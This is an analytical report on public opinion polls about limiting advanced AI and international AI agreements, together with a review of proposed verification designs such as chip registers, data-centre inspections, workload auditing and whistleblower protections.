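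Campaigners' polls tend to find relatively high support for limits on AI. A poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress found that more than two thirds of voters supported a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, reported in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 64 percent thought nobody should build it until scientists agree that it is safe, or ever, while 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible.

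Support for a ban on advanced AI depends heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), whose polling usually helps the case for regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. *The AI Safety Majority* (AIPI, 2026) reports that respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. At least 42 percent of the sample therefore chose the ban only when the alternative was no regulation. Similarly, briefed voters found the Iran deal more attractive after considering the alternatives.

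Nearly all these questions are about what the United States or its companies should do, and leave out what China would do. In the 1950s, support for ending nuclear tests was more than twice as high when the question included Russia. If AI resembles nuclear testing, polls about an American slowdown understate support for a joint one. But support for an American AI slowdown is already high, so it has less room to rise. A pollster could test this by asking half a sample whether the United States should slow down, and the other half whether it should slow down if China does.

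### What people will give up for safety

Politicians who oppose strict AI rules argue that such rules would let China win the AI race. Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown for this reason, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Several pollsters have asked the public about this trade-off.

Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness that had no obvious reason to want a result in favour of caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports one by the firm Change Research. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports Politico's trade-off question.

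| Poll | What caution might cost | For caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | America's lead, which might pass to China | A majority | A minority |
| Politico, September 2026 | Falling behind other countries | Split | Split |

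Support for caution seems to fall as survey questions attach more serious drawbacks to it. Slower progress deters hardly anyone, perhaps because many people want it anyway. Losing to another country is a more serious drawback, and it split the public in the Politico poll.

The last two results are hard to reconcile because the trade-offs were nearly the same. Swartz reports that a majority of 2,702 voters preferred stricter rules even if the lead went to China, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. But Change Research asked about rules, while Politico asked about slowing down, and a respondent may think companies could follow strict rules without slowing down much. The polls also covered different populations, five months apart. The safest conclusion is that many Americans, possibly a majority, would accept some risk of losing the lead. How many would do so depends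 on how likely the question makes the loss sound.

Americans care about leading in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed that June said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and 34 percent said it was somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 percent of 2,000 Americans surveyed that spring rated the importance of American leadership 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. But when people rate both safety and competition, more rate safety as important. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80 percent called human control of AI extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

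Beliefs about which country leads in AI could also affect support for an agreement. In past experiments and polls, Americans were much less willing to close Arctic bases or freeze nuclear arsenals if that would leave Moscow with an advantage. Pew found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought they were level and a third weren't sure. People who think China leads may see a freeze on AI development as locking the United States into second place, but they might equally welcome a treaty that slowed China down. The polls don't show which view is more common, which a negotiator would need to know.

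Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Respondents read one of several short messages about an AI arms race with China, or no message, then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid the dangers of a race. Many agreed with both. Reading about the dangers of an arms race increased support for cooperation. The survey took place four years before ChatGPT's release, and most respondents had probably never considered the idea of an AI arms race, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence of opinion now. But Change Research found the same combination in March 2025, when a majority wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home.

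### Support for international agreements

The highest support for an AI treaty comes from a University of Maryland survey about lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and fire on targets without human control. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 1,202 adults read a briefing and arguments from both sides in summer 2025. Seventy-four percent then wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning these weapons, including 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats. Under the proposal, a UN agency would monitor and enforce the ban, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

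Between 60 and 64 percent of respondents found each argument against the treaty convincing, including the argument that enemies who used such weapons could gain the upper hand. At least a third of the sample must therefore have been convinced by this argument about cheating and still supported the treaty. More people, between 74 and 81 percent, found the arguments for the treaty convincing, including the argument that the weapons could get out of control.

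Support for the treaty had been 81 percent in March 2024. The seven-point fall is larger than chance would usually produce, and a general loss of enthusiasm for regulation can't explain all of it. Over the same period, support for testing AI systems before release fell by only two points, support for restrictions on deepfakes fell by three or four, and support for government audits and for disclosure of training data rose slightly. People may have become more worried about giving up a useful weapon, or less hopeful about treaties. The survey had no question about whether people expected Russia or China to comply, so it can't show whether distrust grew.

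General cooperation on AI is less popular. AIPI asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, and 55 percent said yes, 26 percent said no and 19 percent weren't sure. Republicans supported the standards by 49 to 33 percent. The full wording, in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), included the objection that China might go on developing AI without restrictions. It also compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, and the argument in favour included coordinating with allies. Many supporters may have been thinking of a pact with countries such as Britain or Japan, which wouldn't depend on trusting China.

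A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 had a closer result. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently.

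The three surveys asked different questions, so their results (74, 55 and 51 percent) don't measure a single level of support for AI agreements. The Maryland survey had people read a briefing, then asked them about a ban on one type of weapon. AIPI gave one argument on each side and let people say they weren't sure. Fox gave no arguments, and its alternative answer used the word "independently", which appeals to Americans. The party gap was about 20 points in Fox's poll, 6 in AIPI's and 2 in Maryland's. Party loyalty probably influences answers more when a question simply asks about the country's independence than when it describes the danger.

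### An experiment in seven countries

Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists in Sweden, ran a conjoint experiment that avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same kind of choice. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country.

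Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, left authority with either government or technology companies, and was either national or international. Respondents made these choices separately for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading about the benefits and risks in each area.

Safety mattered most, and averaged over the seven countries, people chose a safety-first proposal about 56 percent of the time and an innovation-first proposal about 44 percent. They also preferred international to national rules, but only by about three points, so making a proposal international would sway few people. The preference for international rules was stronger for warfare, where one country's weapons most obviously threaten another, which fits the popularity of the autonomous weapons treaty in the Maryland survey.

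People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. So support for international rules was weakest in the two countries whose participation matters most. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to research on trade and the environment, where opinion follows a country's competitive position. Brazilians may see international rules as a way to restrain American and Chinese companies, while Americans and Chinese may see them as restraints on their own companies.

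Distrust of the rival is another possible explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. The proposals didn't specify which countries would take part, how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to countries that broke the rules. Respondents who rejected international rules might have expected other countries to break them, or might have wanted their own government in charge. The American result may also combine two opposite preferences, as the even split in the Fox poll did. Across all seven countries, people on the left and right had similar preferences about how to regulate AI. That doesn't rule out a party divide in the United States, because party loyalty there is not the same as a general left-right position.

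Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to rate each proposal from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features scored above the midpoint on average. Americans and Chinese people were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI at all. Their lack of enthusiasm for international rules therefore doesn't mean they oppose such rules, though weak support is easier to lose.

### Three quarters expect China not to comply

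America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project that the former House speaker Newt Gingrich promotes, found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements limiting AI development. Only 4 percent trusted it a great deal. Distrust was higher among Republicans (82 percent) than among swing voters (75 percent) or Democrats (66 percent).

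The group's summary of the poll gives no date or sample size. It mentions a 2022 White House document, and a copy of the summary existed by July 2024, so the poll is more than two years old. The wording may have raised the figure, since "Chinese Communist Party" sounds more threatening than "China". Still, expecting rivals to cheat is normal in the history of arms control. Americans were just as suspicious of the Soviet Union in 1985, less than three years before the Senate approved the INF Treaty almost unanimously.

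In the same poll, 66 percent of respondents preferred policies that limited rapid AI development in the United States to policies that allowed it. At least 40 percent must have both supported limits at home and expected China to break an agreement. This differs slightly from the earlier polls on Syria and Iran, where people supported the deal itself, because someone who wants American limits whatever China does doesn't need to trust Beijing.

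Pollsters seem to have rarely asked whether anyone would detect cheating on an AI agreement or respond to it, so two of the four beliefs in the worked example are nearly unmeasured for AI. Public trust in the American side is a little better documented. AP-NORC found that 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job with it. Low confidence in American negotiators was associated with criticism of SALT II, so distrust of the American side could also hurt an AI deal, even among people who like its terms.

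### Does doubt about China reduce support?

America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent of respondents distrusted China and 66 percent supported limits, but these totals are compatible with opposite conclusions about how distrust affects support. If the two groups overlapped as little as possible, 40 percent of the sample held both views. Support would then be 54 percent among those who distrusted China and 100 percent among everyone else, which would suggest that distrust greatly reduces support. If they overlapped as much as possible, 66 percent held both views. Support would then be 89 percent among those who distrusted China and zero among everyone else, which would suggest that distrust increases support. The true overlap is somewhere between the two and can't be determined from the published totals.

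The party figures offer limited evidence on whether distrust of China was linked to support for limits. Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to distrust China, so a strong link should produce a party gap in support. If the parties differed only in distrust, the smallest overlap between distrust and support would put support at about 62 percent among Republicans and 70 percent among Democrats. The largest overlap would put it at about 73 and 59 percent. Actual support was 66 percent among Republicans and 64 percent among Democrats, which is close to what we would see if distrust made no difference. This test is crude, because Republicans may have had other reasons to want limits that hid an effect of distrust, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

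The strongest evidence that concern about China reduces support for limits comes from a different part of the poll. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, people answered the question about limits again. The share wanting Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent, and the share wanting limits fell from 66 to 50 percent. Limits were still more popular. Everyone heard about the threat, so there is no comparison group, and some people may have changed their answer because they thought the pollster expected it.

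The threat in that question was that China would lead, not that it would cheat. In the worked example, this made the loss L seem larger but did not change p, the chance that China complies. The drop in support therefore shows that a warning about falling behind reduces support for American limits, not that distrust of China's promises reduces support for agreements. An American politician would give the same warning about a unilateral slowdown. A treaty that limited both countries would partly address this concern, provided that people thought China would keep it. Distrust may matter mostly because it makes an agreement that binds both countries look like one that binds only the United States.

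If that is right, doubt might also make people want stricter terms. The climate experiments offer some support for this, since news of China's rising coal use made Americans want a tighter deal. For AI, however, there is little evidence. The treaty in the Maryland survey included an enforcement agency and had more support than AIPI's shared standards, which did not include one. But the two questions differed in many other ways, and every version of the Maryland question included the agency, so it may not have added any support.

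Americans who think China would break an AI agreement can ask for tougher inspections, or they can support export controls to keep advanced chips out of China. Export controls don't require China's consent, which is probably part of their appeal. AIPI found that 64 percent of respondents supported export controls on AI software and hardware for countries such as China and Russia, while 16 percent opposed them. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats, at 72 to 61 percent, while Democrats were keener on shared standards.

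Party affiliation and general opinion of China explain a good deal of these differences. RAND found that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important, but were not much more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND suggests that the worry comes from views of China in general. If so, people who doubt that China would comply with an AI treaty may be expressing distrust of China more than a view about AI or treaties, and would probably expect it to violate an unrelated agreement, such as one on fishing.

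Support for American leadership in AI goes together with opposition to international coordination across parties but not across age groups, so the link probably owes more to party than to any conflict between leading and cooperating. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of people over 64 thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Yet in the Fox poll, older people were slightly more willing than the young to coordinate with other countries, at 54 to 49 percent. Republicans cared more than Democrats about leadership, at 54 to 34 percent, and were much less willing to coordinate.

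Americans' opinion of China has also been improving. Pew Research Center (2026) found in March that most Americans still had an unfavourable view of China but that favourable views had become more common. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) reports that in September more than half the public, including a growing number of Republicans, supported cooperation and engagement with China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports that support for broad cuts in trade with China fell from 57 percent in 2021 to 34 percent, though 59 percent of Republicans still wanted them. If distrust of China on AI follows general opinion of the country, it may now be below 74 percent. But Americans can like a country more and still expect it to cheat, and nobody seems to have repeated the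 question about AI.

The polls suggest that doubt about China's compliance lowers support for AI limits somewhat, mainly because a joint limit starts to look like one that only the United States would keep. Most differences in support between individuals probably come from party and from feelings about China. Doubt may plausibly also raise demand for strict terms, but the evidence for this comes only from climate studies and one question about a treaty. These judgements could easily change, because no American president has yet asked the public to support a detailed AI treaty with China. In 2015, support for the Iran deal among Republicans who had been briefed on it nearly halved after their party came out against it, and support for an AI treaty could fall in the same way.

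Researchers could separate the three explanations with an experiment that described the same AI treaty to everyone, except for its inspections and penalties, which would vary independently. They would tell a random half of respondents that experts expected China to cheat. If doubt lowers support, the half who heard the warning would support the treaty less. If doubt makes people want strict terms, inspections would raise support more in that half than in the other. If support depends mostly on party and feelings about China, the warning would change little. Researchers would have to ask respondents how likely they thought compliance, detection and punishment were, as well as whether they supported the treaty.

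### Chinese opinion

Chinese trust in the United States matters as much to an agreement as American trust in China, but there is much less evidence about it. No pollster seems to have published results on whether the Chinese public expects the United States to keep an AI agreement. The nearest evidence is about the role Chinese people want their country to play in the world. *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports that many want a dominant role and others a shared one. In 2023, 66 percent of Americans preferred a shared role and 22 percent a dominant one. These preferences do not measure trust, because someone who wants China to dominate may dislike shared limits on AI but still expect the United States to honour them.

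Chinese people who doubt Washington can point to its withdrawals from the Iran nuclear deal and, twice, from the Paris Agreement. They may worry less that the United States would hide data centres than that it would leave an AI agreement after the next election.

Some policies that Americans support could add to this distrust. In Steinberg and Tan's experiments, news of American trade barriers made Chinese respondents less supportive of trade. Export controls on AI chips are a trade barrier aimed at China, and 64 percent of American voters support them. These controls may protect Americans against a rival they don't trust, but also make Chinese people less willing to accept the limits on AI that most Americans want.

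## Verifying an AI agreement: which designs could change public belief

Americans who expect China to break an AI agreement, and Chinese people who doubt Washington, would want a way to detect violations. No such system exists yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government in July to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. The signatories said the tools were unavailable and wanted an international effort to develop them (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

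One of the most detailed proposals for those tools is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superhuman AI built with today's methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards such AI. They assume that neither country will trust the other, so most of the draft deals with verification.

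### Why the proposals count chips

Missiles are large, only a few factories can build them, and an inspector who finds more than the agreed number has found a violation. A trained AI model is a computer file that its owner can copy with no loss of performance, so inspectors would learn very little by counting models. A data centre also looks the same from outside whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors in Iran had a similar problem, because the same centrifuges could make reactor fuel or bomb material, but those inspectors could at least measure the uranium.

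Most proposals therefore limit compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for this choice. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and engineers can count the arithmetic operations in a run.

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require permission for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would rule out training that companies were already doing. People could keep using existing models.

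Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Testing a finished system is also difficult, because AI is improving faster than the tests for it, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research. Inspectors might therefore confirm that a country had kept within a compute limit without showing that its AI was safe.

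### Registers and the tracking of new chips

Under the draft, verification would begin with each country listing its AI chips. Countries would have 120 days to report every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move those clusters to declared sites. The list would give the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and countries would update it at least every 90 days. The coalition's technical staff would have to approve transfers in advance. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would exceed that threshold by accident. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform the banned 10²⁴.

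New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals and judged this kind of tracking technically feasible today. China's growing domestic chip industry would need monitors too.

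However, millions of chips are already in use, and the register would depend on their owners and governments to report them honestly. The research group Epoch AI put the world total at 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of them to a company and located the buildings that held 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could identify the owners of most of the rest but might leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten data centres of 100,000 chips each, although many of these chips are probably scattered among ordinary businesses.

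Software on the chips could also help to show where they are. Servers at known locations would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds would put the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a working system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. But chip owners would have to install the software, and one with something to hide could refuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could start checking locations in person immediately, though governments would have to let them into the data centres.

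### What inspectors in a data centre could see

Under the draft, inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites. They could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and watch through cameras that nobody can secretly alter. Physical inspection is the only verification method Ansari reviewed that governments could use now. The IAEA already relies on seals and cameras at nuclear plants. Ansari argues that AI equipment should meet the same standard, under which a determined state might break a seal but could not hide the break.

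The inspection workload depends on the number of sites. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. An organisation the size of the IAEA could probably visit all of those, though keeping permanent teams at each one would take many more people. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres a hundredth of that size, too many for anyone to inspect regularly. The draft would allow the coalition to make countries move their chips into fewer buildings.

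An inspector standing next to a rack of chips can't see what they are computing. If the coalition's staff could not be confident about a site, its operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The rule is drastic, but a voter with no technical knowledge can understand it.

### Recording what the chips do

If chips are allowed to keep running, inspectors would need evidence about the work they are doing. Some of it is available from outside the chip. When thousands of chips train a large model together, they exchange far more data than they do when running a finished one, so network traffic provides clues, as does electricity use. Ansari reports that software using such clues has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators trying to fool it.

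Even at 95 percent accuracy, such software could produce mostly false alarms if few sites were cheating. Suppose it monitors 1,000 data centres, ten of which are secretly training banned models, and it errs 5 percent of the time in either direction. It would flag nine or ten of the violators and about 50 innocent sites, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors could identify the false alarms by looking more closely, but a government that announced every alarm would soon lose credibility, as Washington did with some of its allies over yellow rain.

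Researchers are trying to get more precise evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the electric current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip, which could show whether the chip is doing what its operator declared.

Inspectors could also audit the operator's records. The operator would save copies of the model at intervals during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Inspectors would later choose stretches of training at random and repeat them on computers both sides trust. For example, if the operator had falsified 5 percent of the stretches, inspectors who repeated 60 of them would have about a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. Ansari rates the method as still needing research. It also covers only the work the operator declared.

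*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes to deal with undeclared work by fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves a data centre. Devices on the cables would take the fingerprints, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any of them and check it in a secure facility. An operator might still do forbidden work inside, but would find it very hard to get the results out through the cables. Neither country would have to trust the other's processors. The design is promising but some way from use. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

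The most ambitious proposals would build monitoring into the chips. A chip could count its own operations, or stop working unless it regularly received a coded permit. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. Ansari's review cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would need about four more years to become widespread. If work started now, that would be between 2032 and 2035. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, and think engineers could fit monitoring devices to existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

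According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special hardware and build a shared data centre, checked by both sides, to run the tests. The same report describes severe political obstacles to verifying detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. A ban on autonomous weapons, the most popular AI treaty in American polls, may therefore be one of the hardest to verify.

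### Looking for hidden data centres

None of these devices would reveal a data centre that a government had left off its list. Each country would have to search for hidden sites itself, mainly with satellites and spies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which sorts methods by the access they require, places satellites and spying among the few that need no cooperation from the other side.

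Koopmanschap and Barten examined what might give away data centres of different sizes if their owners made no effort to hide them.

| Computing power, in H100s | Electricity use | What outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | A very large site that is difficult to conceal even on purpose |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers far too big for the building |
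| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

The evidence that data centres become much harder to detect below 10,000 H100s is thin. It comes from one open study, in which software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, because they also intercept communications and recruit informants. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could deliberately hide a facility equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

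Progress in AI would make this problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level of ability has fallen by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four, which would nearly fit in the shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail.

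For this reason the draft would also ban research that makes training much more efficient. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues admit that a project with a few researchers and ordinary computers might still escape notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check such a ban and acknowledges that evaders might learn from published work on verification.

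### Whistleblowers and surprise inspections

A secret project needs staff, and any of them might report it. The draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, set up confidential channels for them, and offer them and their families asylum. Governments could do all this without new technology.

The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know the secret. In an invented example where each of them independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 staff has an 87 percent chance of exposure within the year, and one with 20 staff has an 18 percent chance. A police state could push the individual chance far below 1 percent. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but noted that this might look like paying people to betray their own countries.

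A tip is useful only if someone can investigate it. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and would give a government 24 hours to open a suspected site. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its original members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, blocking an inspection takes the votes of three quarters of the council.

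The consensus rule creates a similar problem for enforcement. The council would have to decide that a country had violated the agreement before calling for sanctions, so it could hardly act against either original member. Countries could still take drastic "protective actions" of their own. In practice, only a possible US response would deter China from cheating, and vice versa. The technical reviews offer little help with enforcement, since Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response to others.

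### What people in six countries preferred

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a conjoint experiment on international AI agreements. In summer 2024 they surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China. Each proposed agreement would include between 40 and 160 countries and came from the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together. It covered either a specific problem, such as job losses or autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general. Enforcement was up to a global body, a group of countries, each country for itself, or nobody.

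The number of member countries mattered most, and people preferred larger agreements. People in all six countries preferred UN-led proposals. They also strongly supported some enforcement arrangements. But the effects were modest, since hardly any feature seems to have moved the share of people choosing a proposal more than about ten points from 50 percent.

Weapons and job losses were among the respondents' biggest worries about AI, yet agreements to protect personal data were more popular than agreements on either. Gallego and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that people may think rules on data are more likely to work. If so, people's doubts about whether an agreement can succeed affect which agreements they want, even when the survey doesn't mention cheating.

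The experiment shows that people care who enforces an agreement, but it doesn't show what they took enforcement to mean. They may have read "global enforcement" as inspectors, penalties or just a treaty that governments take seriously. Gallego and colleagues also varied who wrote the proposal, and a person who trusts the UN to write rules may not trust it to inspect data centres. The UN may have done well partly because it was the only sponsor that did not represent particular countries. Lundgren and Tallberg gave people a choice between national and international rules, and Americans had no clear preference. So Americans may like the UN better than other international sponsors without wanting any international body to have authority over AI.

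### Whom people would trust

The RAND survey that measured how much Americans value leadership in AI also asked about oversight (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). Of the 2,000 respondents, 78 percent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48 percent gave it a 10. The survey then asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, and the most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and private companies. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

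Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people who chose it may have distrusted everyone on the list. That would be worse for a treaty, because information might persuade people who are undecided but would do less to persuade people who distrust every possible inspector.

After allowing for age, sex and income, the odds that people chose a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23 percent higher for each extra point of importance they gave to monitoring. For each extra point of concern about China leading in AI, the odds of choosing the US government were about 14 percent higher, but the odds of choosing a multinational partnership were not clearly different. People who worry about China seem to want their own government in charge, but there is little sign that the worry turns them against partnerships. However, respondents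 were not told which countries the partnership would include, and many may have pictured American allies.

Surveys that name the rival country are less encouraging. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China about who could be trusted on AI. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between. Those who favoured international cooperation trusted all of them more, including the rival. The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation* reports that about half of respondents across 25 countries thought the EU could manage AI responsibly, and that fewer said the same of the United States or China. GovAI's review of polls, *What does the public think about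 AI*, describes trust in technology companies as low to middling and trust in governments as often not high either.

These surveys cover who should regulate or run AI, not who would report honestly on another country's data centres. The closest evidence on inspectors comes from nuclear polls. In 1946 most Americans liked the idea of international teams searching for atomic bombs, but in 2015 fewer than half had much confidence in the monitoring of Iran, and the IAEA's later clean reports seem to have reassured few doubters. An AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA might do its job well without convincing the public.

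The choice of inspector would also divide the two governments. At a UN meeting on AI, the White House official Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance", while China strongly supported a global framework, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Gallego and colleagues found that Americans preferred the UN as a sponsor, but their survey predates this dispute between Washington and Beijing. Many Republicans followed their president on the INF Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and might also follow him on this issue.

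The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines national and international verification. The United States and China would each run their own verification, and the coalition's staff would have to give both countries everything they learned. An American who distrusted the international staff could rely on American analysts who had seen the same data. This fits Li's finding that people trust their own government most, but the design would do less to reassure Americans who suspect their own government of hiding or inventing violations.

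### Which design answers which doubt

The table matches designs to the doubts they might address. "Tested" means an experiment measured how something close to the design affected support for an agreement. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from other agreements or from polls that did not isolate the design's effect. None of the studies described here measured whether an AI verification design changed what people believed about compliance, detection or punishment.

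| Doubt | Design | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival will cheat | Chip register and limits on new chips | Untested | These would make cheating slower and more expensive, but people may not expect less of it |
| The rival will cheat | Opening sites as a sign of good faith | Inferred, weakly | Americans whose trust in Moscow had grown by 1988 credited Gorbachev and Soviet openness more than treaties |
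| Cheating would go unnoticed | Inspectors in data centres | Inferred | Many supporters of the Iran deal trusted the monitors without trusting Iran |
| Cheating would go unnoticed | Satellites and other remote monitoring | Inferred, discouraging | Support for the test ban did not rise after monitors detected North Korean tests |
| Cheating would go unnoticed | Devices that record chip use | Untested | None |
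| Cheating would go unnoticed | Protection for whistleblowers | Untested | None |
| Nothing would follow detection | A named body to enforce the rules | Tested for support | Gallego and colleagues varied who would enforce AI agreements |
| Nothing would follow detection | Automatic penalties | Inferred | A description of the Iran deal that included penalties raised support, but so might its other details |
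| Nothing would follow detection | Remote switches that turn chips off | Untested | None |
| The inspector is biased | UN leadership | Tested for support | Gallego and colleagues tested the UN as a sponsor of proposals, not as an inspector |
| The inspector is biased | Parallel American and Chinese checks | Inferred | Li found that people trust their own government most on AI |

Most voters can't judge whether a device that fingerprints network traffic works, so they would have to believe the experts. Inspectors who count chips, or check that a machine is off, are easier to picture. Reagan could point to American inspectors at a Soviet factory gate. Simple checks may therefore persuade the public more than technically better ones, though this is a guess. An experiment could test it by giving everyone the same chance of detection, attributing it to inspectors for half the sample and to devices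 for the other half, and asking how likely they think a cheat is to get caught.

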